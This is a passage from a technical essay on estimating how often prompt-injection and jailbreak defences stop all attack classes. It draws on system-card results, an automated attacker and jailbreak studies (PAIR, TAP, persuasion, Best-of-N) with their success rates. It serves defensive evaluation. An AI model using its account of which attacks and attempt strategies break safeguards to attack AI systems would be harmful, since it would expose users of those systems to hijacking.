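Because a missing class is a missing factor of at most one, the product over the known classes is an upper limit on overall success if the classes are independent. Write r for the probability that the defence stops every unlisted class:

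P = r × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

If blocks are independent, a defense that stops each of ten listed classes 99% of the time has a 90.4% chance of stopping all ten. If the list omits a class with a block rate, r, of 80%, the true figure is 72.4%. Raising all ten listed classes to 99.9% would increase it to 79.2%, and further work on them could not take it above 80%. Without independence, the product of the listed rates is no longer a strict upper limit on the true figure, because a tendency to stop the listed classes together can raise that figure by more than the omitted class lowers it.

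Nobody can measure r directly, but it isn't necessarily low. A defence that targets a general feature of attacks may stop kinds its designers never considered. For example, training a model to ignore any instruction that doesn't come from its user might do this, while a filter that recognises familiar attack text is less likely to.

He and colleagues tested three defenses against five published kinds of attack. Their full system, PIPETTE, retrains an agent on varied attacks and teaches it to check that each action serves the user's request. They left the five kinds of attack out of its training. PromptGuard is a filter that screens incoming content, and CaMeL isolates untrusted content from the part of the agent that plans its actions. The table shows attack success rates on Qwen3-4B, over 420 cases for each attack. The last two rows are products of the corresponding block rates and assume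 independence.

| Attack | No defence | PromptGuard | CaMeL | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IgnorePrev | 25.24% | 0.00% | 0.95% | 0.24% |
| InjecAgent | 25.71% | 0.00% | 0.95% | 0.00% |
| ChatInject | 46.19% | 0.24% | 0.95% | 1.43% |
| ImportantMsgs | 27.38% | 20.00% | 2.86% | 0.24% |
| ToolKnow | 41.90% | 31.19% | 2.86% | 0.48% |
| Product, first three attacks | 29.9% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
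| Product, all five attacks | 12.6% | 54.9% | 91.7% | 97.6% |

A defender who knew only the first three attacks would have chosen PromptGuard and expected an overall success rate of 99.8%. Including the other two classes lowers that rate to 54.9%. Leaving them out would have changed PIPETTE's rate by less than one percentage point.

This supports the reply, but "unseen" here means absent from training. All five attacks were already public, and some may resemble attacks that PIPETTE-Red discovered itself. PIPETTE did less well against the two methods that keep revising their attacks, though still far better than no defence. On GPT-OSS-20B, the most vulnerable of the three models tested this way, the stronger method hijacked 37 of the 40 selected tasks before retraining and 4 afterwards.

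The competition was a harder test because participants could invent their own attacks. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, stopped 99.5% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model, and only 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5. Models can therefore have general resistance to new attacks, and some have much more than others. But high average resistance did not make every scenario safe, since participants found at least one attack that worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

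Another kind of general defence limits the damage a successful attack can do. In OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity argues for containing what a fooled agent can reach before it acts. An agent without permission to send money can't send it to a thief, whatever technique the thief uses, even one that nobody has listed, but it also can't pay its user's bills.

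## Repeated attempts within one class

An attacker who fails with one hidden instruction can write another, so the block rate for a class depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Write q for the attack success rate of a single attempt and k for the number of attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability q, whatever happened to the others, the defence holds for all k attempts with probability

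b(k) = (1 − q)ᵏ

The product rule also applies to repeated attempts. A defence that faces ten classes and 200 attempts in each has to block all 2,000 attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the probability of blocking them all is (1 − q)ⁿᵏ, where n is the number of classes and k is the number of attempts per class. The way a fixed total of attempts is divided among the classes doesn't change this probability.

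Extra attempts therefore reduce the share of attacks a defence can let through as fast as extra classes do. To block every attempt across ten classes 90% of the time, a defence can let through about one attempt in 95 if the attacker gets one attempt per class. With ten attempts per class it can let through one in 950, and with 200 attempts per class, one in 19,000.

### Testing the formula on 200 attempts

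The Claude Opus 5 system card reports prompt-injection tests with 200 attempts per scenario and gives both the per-attempt and per-scenario rates that the formula connects. For the coding test, Anthropic says Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on the test scenarios against earlier models and then used it on the new ones. This training ended before the test began, so q should stay roughly constant across attempts, as the formula assumes. In the computer-use test, the attacker trained directly on the test cases.

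The table compares the formula's result for each model's average rate with the number of scenarios that Shade broke, meaning that at least one attempt succeeded. It covers only runs with extended reasoning and without extra safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published in September, reports that Gray Swan had mislabelled the other runs of Anthropic's newest models as "without thinking" when the models were reasoning.

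| Test and model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, predicted | Scenarios broken, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 19 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 14 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
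| Computer use, Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 14 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Computer use, Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

The prediction is too high in every row, usually by a factor of two or more. For Opus 4.8 in coding, the formula gives each scenario less than a one in two million chance of withstanding 200 attempts, yet 17 of the 40 scenarios did.

Chance can't explain this. Opus 5's 0.56% rate in coding comes from 45 successes in 8,000 attempts. If those successes had been spread at random among the 40 scenarios, they would have landed in about 27 of them, but they landed in only 13. The per-attempt rate alone also doesn't show how many scenarios an attacker can break. Opus 5's rates are almost identical in coding (0.56%) and computer use (0.54%), but Shade broke about a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios.

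### Why the average misleads

The prediction was wrong because it used the average rate for every scenario. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so successes cluster in the easy ones, and a second success in the same scenario doesn't increase the number of broken scenarios. Unequal rates always make the expected number of broken scenarios lower than the average rate would predict.

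Let qᵢ be the success rate of one attempt in scenario i, and let m be the average of these rates. The chance that scenario i holds for k attempts is (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ. As a function of q, the curve (1 − q)ᵏ is convex, which means that it bends upward: its second derivative, k(k − 1)(1 − q)ᵏ⁻², is never negative between 0 and 1. A convex curve never drops below any of its tangent lines. Taking the tangent at the average rate m gives, for every scenario,

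(1 − qᵢ)ᵏ ≥ (1 − m)ᵏ − k(1 − m)ᵏ⁻¹(qᵢ − m)

Now average both sides over all the scenarios. The differences qᵢ − m average to zero, so the last term vanishes and leaves

average of (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ ≥ (1 − m)ᵏ

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The left side is the share of scenarios that should hold, and the right side is the share that the average rate predicts. For two or more attempts, the two sides are equal only if every scenario has the same rate.

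The prediction is therefore a ceiling on the expected share of broken scenarios. The floor is m, because (1 − q)ᵏ is never more than 1 − q. The expected share equals m when attacks always work in some scenarios and never in the rest. Opus 4.8's rate of 7.14% in computer use is one in 14, so a single scenario in which every attempt succeeded could have produced it alone. Attacks broke seven of the 14 scenarios, but the rate was compatible with any number from one to 14.

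Suppose 20 of 100 scenarios are weak, with an attack success rate of 4.6% per attempt, and the other 80 are strong, with a rate of 0.1%. The average rate is 1%.

| Attempts per scenario | Broken if all 100 have a rate of 1% | Broken with 20 weak and 80 strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 27.4 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 34.5 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 70.6 |

The average rate is accurate enough for a handful of attempts. After 100 attempts, attackers have succeeded in nearly all the weak scenarios. An attacker who is still trying is almost certainly facing a strong one, so the chance that the next attempt works has dropped from 1% to about 0.11%.

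Someone who doesn't know whether a scenario is weak or strong should therefore become more confident in the defence with each failed attempt, even though the attempts within any one scenario are independent. A sensible attacker would reach the same conclusion and try elsewhere.

The column for equal rates is the right one for an attacker who tries a new, randomly picked scenario each time, because every attempt then has the average chance of success. For this attacker, 200 attempts have an 86.6% chance of producing at least one breach, compared with 34.5% if all 200 are aimed at one randomly chosen scenario. With Opus 5's coding results, the chance is about 67% when the attempts are spread across scenarios and 32.5% when they all target one.

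The figure a defender needs depends on whether the attacker wants a particular victim or will accept any victim. Prompt injection makes the second kind of attack easy because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. But if copies of the same agent read that email, the thousand attempts are far from independent, so the formula would exaggerate this attacker's chances too.

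The mistake grows when the rates are multiplied across classes. For ten independent classes like Opus 5's coding test, with 200 attempts in each, the measured per-scenario rate gives an overall block rate of about 2%. The predicted per-scenario rate, 32.5%, would give 0.0013%, about 1,500 times too low. For repeated attempts, the product should therefore use a block rate measured over the full number of attempts rather than a per-attempt rate raised to a power.

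### Scenarios that held for 200 attempts

Anthropic's own results suggest that some of the scenarios that held could still be broken with more attempts.

Anthropic ran each test a second time with "probes", which inspect what an agent's tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Against Mythos 5 in coding, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. So at least three scenarios withstood 200 attempts without the probes but broke with them. Probes should make attacks harder, so the most likely explanation is that these three were vulnerable all along, at success rates low enough for 200 attempts to miss. If each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success, a scenario will withstand 200 attempts 37% of the time. Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern in computer use, where the per-attempt success rate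 fell from 7.14% to 5.11% but the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 8.

Counts of broken scenarios are also noisy, because they depend on a few rare successes that can occur in different scenarios when the test is repeated.

They also respond differently to changes in the defence. In September, Anthropic began to run these tests with an arrangement that its users also meet: if a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content triggers, an older model answers in place of the new one. In the coding test that older model was Opus 4.8, which is much easier to hijack. Anthropic reports how many of the valid responses came from it:

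| Model under test, coding | Responses from Opus 4.8 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 99% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 95% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 57% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

The per-attempt attack success rate is 72% lower for Opus 5 than for Fable 5, but Shade still broke 27 scenarios with Opus 5, compared with 31 with Fable 5. An attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to reach the weaker model and succeed. If about half reach it, the attacker has roughly 100 chances. Sending some traffic to a stronger model therefore reduces the average success rate much more than it reduces a persistent attacker's chance of succeeding at least once.

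The comparison is loose, because the 57% counts responses, not attempts, and because only 23 scenarios were broken when Opus 4.8 was tested alone in July. It does explain why Opus 5 looks so much worse in September than in July, since the July figures describe the model by itself and the September figures describe a mixture of two models. Both sets of figures also come from tests against one attacker, and a stronger version of Shade broke all 40 scenarios.

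### Risk after 1, 10 and 15 attempts

Anthropic calls its 200-attempt test deliberately permissive, since real attackers don't know the exact setting they are attacking and each extra attempt raises the risk of detection. Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection covers fewer attempts. It measures the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. The version in the September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the attacks were chosen from submissions to public competitions because they worked against several models.

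The attacks come from a fixed list, with about 49 per scenario on average. The 15 attempts are probably 15 separate entries from that list, because UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which describes a newer Gray Swan tracker, refers to 15 different attacks. Avoiding repeats slightly helps the attacker. If exactly one of 49 attacks works in some scenario, 15 different attacks will include it 31% of the time, compared with 27% for 15 random picks with repeats allowed. But this attacker learns nothing from failed attempts and has no more attacks to try after the last entry.

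The last column below is the formula's prediction from the one-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The gap between the predicted and measured values for Fable 5.1 comes from rounding. Anthropic counts five successes in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%, from which the formula predicts 1.05%. Rounding doesn't explain the small gaps for the other two models. Even with the lowest rates that round to 0.4% and 0.6%, the formula predicts 5.1% and 7.9%, and the measured values are lower.

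As in the made-up example, clustering is hardly noticeable when rates are low and attempts are few, but it becomes noticeable as the rates rise. On the July version of the benchmark, Anthropic reports a rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15 attempts, compared with the 38% that the formula predicts for 15.

The benchmark's figures also depend heavily on the list of attacks. Opus 5's risk after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Between the two runs, Gray Swan's list gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the September run included the switch to an older model. Anthropic now leaves out models that people attacked in the competitions, because attackers tailor their submissions to those models, which then score worse.

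Later models have mostly matched or improved on these numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test. According to UA.News, the chance of compromise across 15 attacks in the newer tracker ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The Claude models are close behind Google's.

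Jensen's inequality also gives a lower limit on the per-attempt success rate behind such a figure. If all scenarios were equally hard, a 94.3% chance of compromise in 15 attempts would require a success rate of 17.4% per attempt. When difficulty varies, more of the successes fall in scenarios that are already compromised, so the true average must be at least 17.4% if the attempts within each scenario are independent. For Gemini 4 Argon, the same calculation gives at least 0.16%.

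### Best-of-N jailbreaking and its power law

Researchers met the same puzzle earlier with jailbreaks. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues resent a harmful request to a model, making small random changes to how it was written each time, until the model complied. With up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests, they got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models and those rates are long out of date, but the shape of the curve relating success rate to number of attempts has held up better.

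If every request had been equally hard, 89% after 10,000 attempts would imply a success rate of about one in 4,500. The curve would then have stayed near zero for a long time, with 2% of requests broken after 100 attempts and 20% after 1,000, before shooting up. What Hughes and colleagues saw was an earlier start and a slower climb. Writing S for the share of requests broken after k attempts, their curves were close to a power law:

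−ln S ≈ a × k⁻ᶜ

where a and c are constants that differ between models. Once S is near 1, −ln S is almost the same as 1 − S, the share of requests that the model still refuses. So that share shrinks as a power of k, which is far slower than the exponential decline in (1 − q)ᵏ.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined this contradiction in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They used the jailbreak data and a second dataset in which small language models made thousands of attempts at mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of never succeeding fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula requires. The power law appeared only in the average over problems, and they traced it to a small share of problems with extremely low success rates.

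After k attempts, the requests still unbroken are roughly those with a success rate below 1/k, because an easier request would probably have been broken by then. If the share of requests with a success rate below q shrinks like qᶜ as q approaches zero, the share still unbroken after k attempts must therefore shrink like k⁻ᶜ. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unbroken after k attempts is the integral of (1 − q)ᵏ over that range, which is exactly 1/(k + 1). After 99 attempts, 1% of the requests are still unbroken, whereas the simple formula, using the average success rate of 50%, would leave practically none.

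Cutting the surviving share to a tenth takes about ten times as many attempts when c = 1, as in that case, and a hundred times as many when c = 0.5.

The jailbreak curve for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, did not follow a power law, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that its success rates lacked the tail of very hard requests that their account requires. They also forecast the exponent c from the distribution of single-attempt success rates, with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting the curve directly. In a follow-up, *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the usual fits are unreliable when data are scarce. They modelled the success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and recommended using more of the test attempts on the hardest problems.

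That advice applies to Opus 5's 13 broken scenarios out of 40. It may be that those 13 are open, with an average success rate of about 1.7% per attempt, and the other 27 are closed. Or all 40 may be open, with rates that trail off smoothly toward zero. A gamma distribution, a standard curve for rates of this kind, can match both the 0.56% average and the 13 broken scenarios. Both readings predict the same number of broken scenarios after 200 attempts, but after 1,000 the first predicts 13 and the second about 20. To decide between them, the tester has to make more attempts on the 27 that held, since more attempts on the 13 would help little.

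## When success against one class is linked to success against another

Attacks from different classes can succeed in the same scenarios, just as repeated attempts within one class often do. If instructions hidden in emails and instructions hidden in web pages work in the same scenarios, an attacker gains little by trying both, but if they work in different scenarios, trying both nearly doubles the number of breaches. The block rates of the separate classes limit how much their successes can overlap, but they aren't enough to calculate the actual overlap.

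Take 100 scenarios and ten classes of attack, each of which succeeds in five scenarios. If all ten classes succeed in the same five, the defence holds in the other 95. If no two classes succeed in the same scenario, the attacks break 50 and the defence holds in 50. Any other pattern gives a result in between. With uᵢ as the attack success rate of class i and bᵢ as its block rate, overall defence success P always satisfies

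max(0, 1 − u₁ − u₂ − … − uₙ) ≤ P ≤ min(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. They hold however the classes are linked.

| Classes and block rate | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 10 at 95% | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 10 at 90% | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |
| 50 at 99% | 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 50 at 95% | 0% | 7.7% | 95% |

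When the attack success rates add up to a small number, the product lies just above the lower limit. Two independent classes that each succeed 5% of the time both succeed in only 0.25% of scenarios, so independence is already close to the worst case, in which successes never coincide. For ten classes at 99%, links between the classes can lower overall success by at most 0.4 percentage points below the product, but they can raise it by up to 8.6 points. A defender with high block rates therefore risks little by assuming independence, and may be far too pessimistic. (For layers of defence, which one attack must get past in turn, failures that coincide hurt the defender instead.)

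### A hidden common factor

Classes become linked when something affects the defence's chances against all of them at once. Suppose a defence is equally likely to be strong, with a block rate of 99% against every class, or weak, with a block rate of 91%. The average is 95%. Once we know which kind of defence it is, the classes are independent, so overall success over n classes is

P = ½ × 0.99ⁿ + ½ × 0.91ⁿ

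| Classes | If strong | If weak | Average of the two | Product at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 38.9% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 15.2% | 48.5% | 35.8% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.9% | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.01% | 18.3% | 0.6% |

The defence succeeds against all 50 classes about four times as often as the product predicts. This is again due to Jensen's inequality, but here the block rate varies between defences instead of between scenarios. Each block is also evidence that the defence is strong. After it has stopped ten classes, the chance that it is strong rises from 50% to 70%, and the expected block rate for the eleventh class rises from 95% to 96.6%.

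The link is very hard to detect from any two classes alone. The defence stops both 90.41% of the time, compared with 90.25% under independence, and a tester would need several thousand paired trials to measure so small a difference reliably. Testing many classes together reveals the link much sooner.

The meaning of the 31% depends on whether the defence's strength varies between customers or between requests. If it varies between customers, half have a defence that stops all 50 classes 60.5% of the time and half have one that almost never does, so no customer has a 31% success rate. It would be worth paying to find out which defence a customer has. If the same defence is strong on some requests and weak on others, 31% is the share of requests on which it would stop every class.

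Jailbreak success often varies between requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to each of 150 small language models. Of these, 1,212 placed one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 jailbreak templates. The models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and to give in to the strongest templates. A request that is hard to recognise as harmful is more likely to get through with many templates, so the outcomes for different templates are linked even though the templates have nothing else in common.

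### A shared cause of failure

A more extreme link arises when a single fault lets every class through. A filter that all classes must pass might be switched off by mistake, for example. Let c be the probability of such a fault, and let a be the block rate for each class when the fault is absent. If the classes are otherwise independent,

P = (1 − c) × aⁿ

However close a comes to 100%, overall success can't exceed 1 − c. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure.

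With c at 2% and a at 97%, a tester would measure a block rate of 95.1% for each class. For ten classes, the product of the measured rates is 60%, but actual overall success is 72%. If the defender removes nine-tenths of the failures specific to each class, raising a to 99.7%, overall success reaches 95%. Removing all of them would raise it only to 98%, so a target of 99% would be out of reach until someone fixed the shared fault.

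If the measured block rates are fixed, shared failures help the defender because they add less to the total failure rate than separate failures would. But they also make it harder to reach a target by improving one class at a time. The defender should subtract the shared fault from the failure budget before dividing the rest among the classes. With a 5% budget and ten classes, a 2% shared fault leaves about 3%, or 0.3% per class instead of 0.5%.

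Jailbreaks from different classes may share a cause. When a language model refuses a request, its internal activity shows a pattern called the "refusal direction", and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts weaken this pattern. If every jailbreak worked only in this way, all the classes would exploit the same weakness.

Later measurements suggest that the weakness is only partly shared. *HARC* (2026) measures a model's refusal signal separately from its harm-recognition signal as the model reads the prompt, and compares three attacks. DAN, a role-play attack, suppresses the refusal signal but leaves harm recognition intact. PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt, suppresses harm recognition while the refusal signal stays active. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppresses both. A repair that protected only the refusal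 signal might therefore do little against PAIR. However, these measurements concern how the attacks work, and two attacks that work differently can still succeed on the same requests.

### When strengthening one class weakens another

Links can also make overall success lower than the product of the block rates. Suppose a company can set its email agent to be strict about attachments or strict about web pages, but not both, and uses each setting for half its tasks. Each setting blocks every attack of the class it is strict about and 90% of attacks of the other class. Averaged over all tasks, each class has a block rate of 95%, and the product is 90.25%. Overall success is actually 90%, the lowest figure that the two rates allow, because every task has one class at 100% and the other at 90%.

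The loss is small because the block rates are high. If the neglected class always got through, each class would average a 50% block rate and the product of the two rates would be 25%, but the actual overall success rate would be zero.

A more damaging error in practice is to measure both classes, strengthen the defence against one, and keep using the old figure for the other. The product is then wrong even if the classes are independent, because one of its factors is out of date.

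Researchers first studied such trade-offs closely in image recognition. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it in ways that a person would hardly notice. The usual defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on such altered pictures. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that in one simple setting no classifier can resist two kinds of change at once.

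In their setting, each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually matches the label, and many weak features that each lean slightly toward it. One attacker can shift every feature by a small amount, and the other can change a single feature by a large amount. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the small shifts, but the second attacker can defeat it by flipping that feature. Adding up the weak features instead protects the classifier from the second attacker but leaves it vulnerable to the first, who can shift them all.

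No cleverer combination helps. The first attacker can take an example labelled +1 and push its weak features until they look like those of a −1. The second can take an example labelled −1 and flip its strong feature. Both altered examples now have a strong feature that points toward +1 and weak features that point toward −1, with exactly the same probabilities. The classifier can't tell them apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same argument applies with the labels exchanged. Counting a correct label as a block, the two block rates must therefore satisfy

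b₁ + b₂ ≤ 1

A classifier that resists the first attack 90% of the time can resist the second at most 10% of the time. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical limit for small shifts combined with rotating or moving the picture.

Outcomes against two attack classes can be positively linked even when there is a forced trade-off between the block rates. For example, a classifier that always answers +1 is right on the same half of the examples whatever either attacker does. Each block rate is 50%, and overall success is also 50%, twice the 25% given by multiplying the rates.

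Tramèr and Boneh point out that their setting is much simpler than real data, so the proof doesn't show that real classifiers face the same limit. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of 21 kinds of attack, including simulated fog, snow and blur as well as changes to individual pixels. Their results suggest that much depends on the training method. They started with a classifier that already resisted small changes to every pixel, briefly trained it further on one kind of attack at a time, and measured its accuracy against the others after each round. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. Training on pixel changes helped against most of the weather-like attacks, but training on most of those attacks reduced resistance to pixel changes.

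When Wang and colleagues mixed all 21 attacks in one training run, average accuracy under attack rose from 33.5% to 51.8% on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. Resistance to pixel changes fell slightly as they added other kinds of attack, but the average kept improving. Most of the conflict between defenses against different attacks seems to come from training on one attack after another, which lets the classifier lose what it learned earlier.

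Language models can show the same trade-off. In *MixAT* (2025), a study of adversarial training, researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B to refuse harmful requests that had been reworded persuasively. On 40 test requests, the success rate of persuasion attacks fell from 60% to 35%, but the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method that evolves jailbreak prompts, rose from 17.5% to 55%.

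The product of the block rates for these two classes was 33% before the training and 29% after it. A defender who updated only the persuasion figure would have expected it to rise to 54%. AutoDAN's success rose from 7 requests to 22, a jump too large to be chance in the choice of requests. But the training doesn't always have this effect. On a smaller model, Zephyr-7B, it cut AutoDAN's success from 90% to 2.5%.

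### Measuring all the classes on the same cases

The direct way to measure a defense's overall success is to try every attack class on the same cases and count the cases in which no attack succeeds. Image researchers have done this for years and call it robustness to a "union" of attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier on CIFAR10 against both small changes to every pixel and larger changes concentrated on fewer pixels. It labelled 64.1% of pictures correctly on average across the two attacks, and 61.1% correctly when the attacker could choose the more effective attack for each picture. These figures imply that it resisted both attacks on 61.1% of pictures, exactly one on 6.0%, and neither on 32.9%. If the two outcomes had been independent, it would have resisted both on at most 41%.

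Tramèr and Boneh likewise concluded that, for most pictures, their models were robust either to every kind of attack or to none. They suggest that some pictures are easier to classify robustly, which is a hidden common factor of the sort described above.

The trade-off remained despite positive dependence. Classifiers trained against only one attack reached 71.0% and 66.2% against that attack, so a single classifier with no trade-off could have reached 66.2% against both. The combined classifier fell about five points short of that. It still did far better than the 71.0% classifier, which reached only 16.4% when the attacker could use either method.

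Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved the training by building each practice attack from several kinds of change. At every step, their method tried each kind and kept the one that most increased the classifier's error. The table gives their accuracy results on CIFAR10 against three types of pixel change, each named after the mathematical measure that limits its size. "Average" training uses an example of each attack for every picture, and "worst case" training uses only the most damaging one.

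| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Product | All three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 15.6% |
| Worst case | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 10.9% | 34.9% |
| Average | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 14.9% | 40.6% |
| Maini and colleagues' method | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 16.4% | 47.0% |

In every row, the measured result is close to the lowest of the three rates and about three times their product. The new method's success rate against ℓ∞ attacks is less than three points below that of the specialist in the first row, but its overall success rate is three times as high.

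Part of the link comes from pictures that the classifier in the last row mislabels even when nobody has altered them. These make up 18.9% of the pictures and count as failures against all three attacks, so they are a shared cause with c at 18.9%. If outcomes on the remaining pictures were independent, overall success would be about 25%. That is higher than the product but only about half of the measured 47%, so the pictures that the classifier labels correctly must also vary a great deal in how easy they are to attack.

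Testing each attack separately also misses mixtures of attacks. Tramèr and Boneh combined small pixel changes with slight rotations and shifts, using a reduced amount of each. When the attacker had to choose one method per picture, their classifier was 65.7% accurate on CIFAR10. Against the mixture, its accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. A mixture is in effect another class, and neither the product of the original classes' block rates nor the measured result for those classes includes it.

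### Links between jailbreak classes

*MixAT* reports the same count for language models. It tests each of 40 harmful requests directly and with six attack methods, and records how often at least one of the seven succeeds. The table converts the results for the open model Llama 3 8B into overall defence success and compares them with the product and the Fréchet bounds.

The CAT and LAT rows add training on small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. PAP-AT adds training on persuasive rewordings. DualAT uses rewordings and numerical changes in separate batches, while MixAT applies the numerical changes to the reworded prompts.

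| Added training | Lowest possible | Product | Measured | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| CAT | 0% | 9.7% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| PAP-AT | 0% | 12.8% | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| LAT | 20.0% | 40.8% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| DualAT | 37.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| MixAT | 72.5% | 73.7% | 75.0% | 77.5% |

The measured figure is higher than the product every time. With only 40 requests, each worth 2.5 points, any single gap could be partly due to chance, but six gaps in the same direction suggest positive dependence. The relative gap is largest for the undefended model, where the measured figure is 20 times the product. It nearly disappears for the best-defended model, because only one attack still works often and the bounds allow dependence to change the figure only slightly.

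Classes that look closely related can also be nearly independent. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran three versions of PAIR on 100 harmful requests, instructing the attacking model to use role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. With a single round each, the three versions succeeded against the open model Mistral-7B on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If they were independent, all three would fail on 51% of requests, and they did fail on 52%. With three rounds, the success rates rose to 53%, 55% and 69%, and all three failed on 12% of requests, compared with the 6.6% expected under independence. Results for a second model, Qwen3-0.6B, were similar.

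Near-independence is surprising because one tool produced all these attacks, but luck may explain it. In a single round, success depends partly on how the attacking model happens to word its prompt, and that luck doesn't carry over from one version to the next. With more rounds, the luck averages out and the difficulty of the request matters more, which would explain why the link becomes clearer.

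The same study found a much stronger link in an attack that teaches the target model a code. Six settings that differed only in the number of worked examples each succeeded on 49% to 81% of requests. If their successes were independent, 0.1% of requests would have withstood all six, but 5% did. Maple and colleagues recommend that every study of an attack with adjustable settings report the share of requests that at least one setting breaks. This takes little extra work, because the tester has already collected the responses and only has to count them differently.

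### Tree search and persuasion against three Claude models

A much larger test shows what is lost without that count. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The test used 7,826 harmful requests ("intents") in ten categories, including privacy, cybersecurity and child safety. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that the response was harmful.

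The attacks belong to four families. In TAP, a tree search, the attacking model grows a branching set of prompts and keeps only the promising ones. PAIR repeatedly refines prompts in response to refusals. In PAP, a persuasion attack, the attacking model rewords the request once and gets no feedback. The last family, h4rm3l, applies fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
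|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Refinement loop (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises (h4rm3l) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Tree search and persuasion are the two families that allow a proper comparison, because Franco ran both on every intent against all three models. The PAIR runs covered only some of the intents, and the h4rm3l rate is an average over six disguises per intent.

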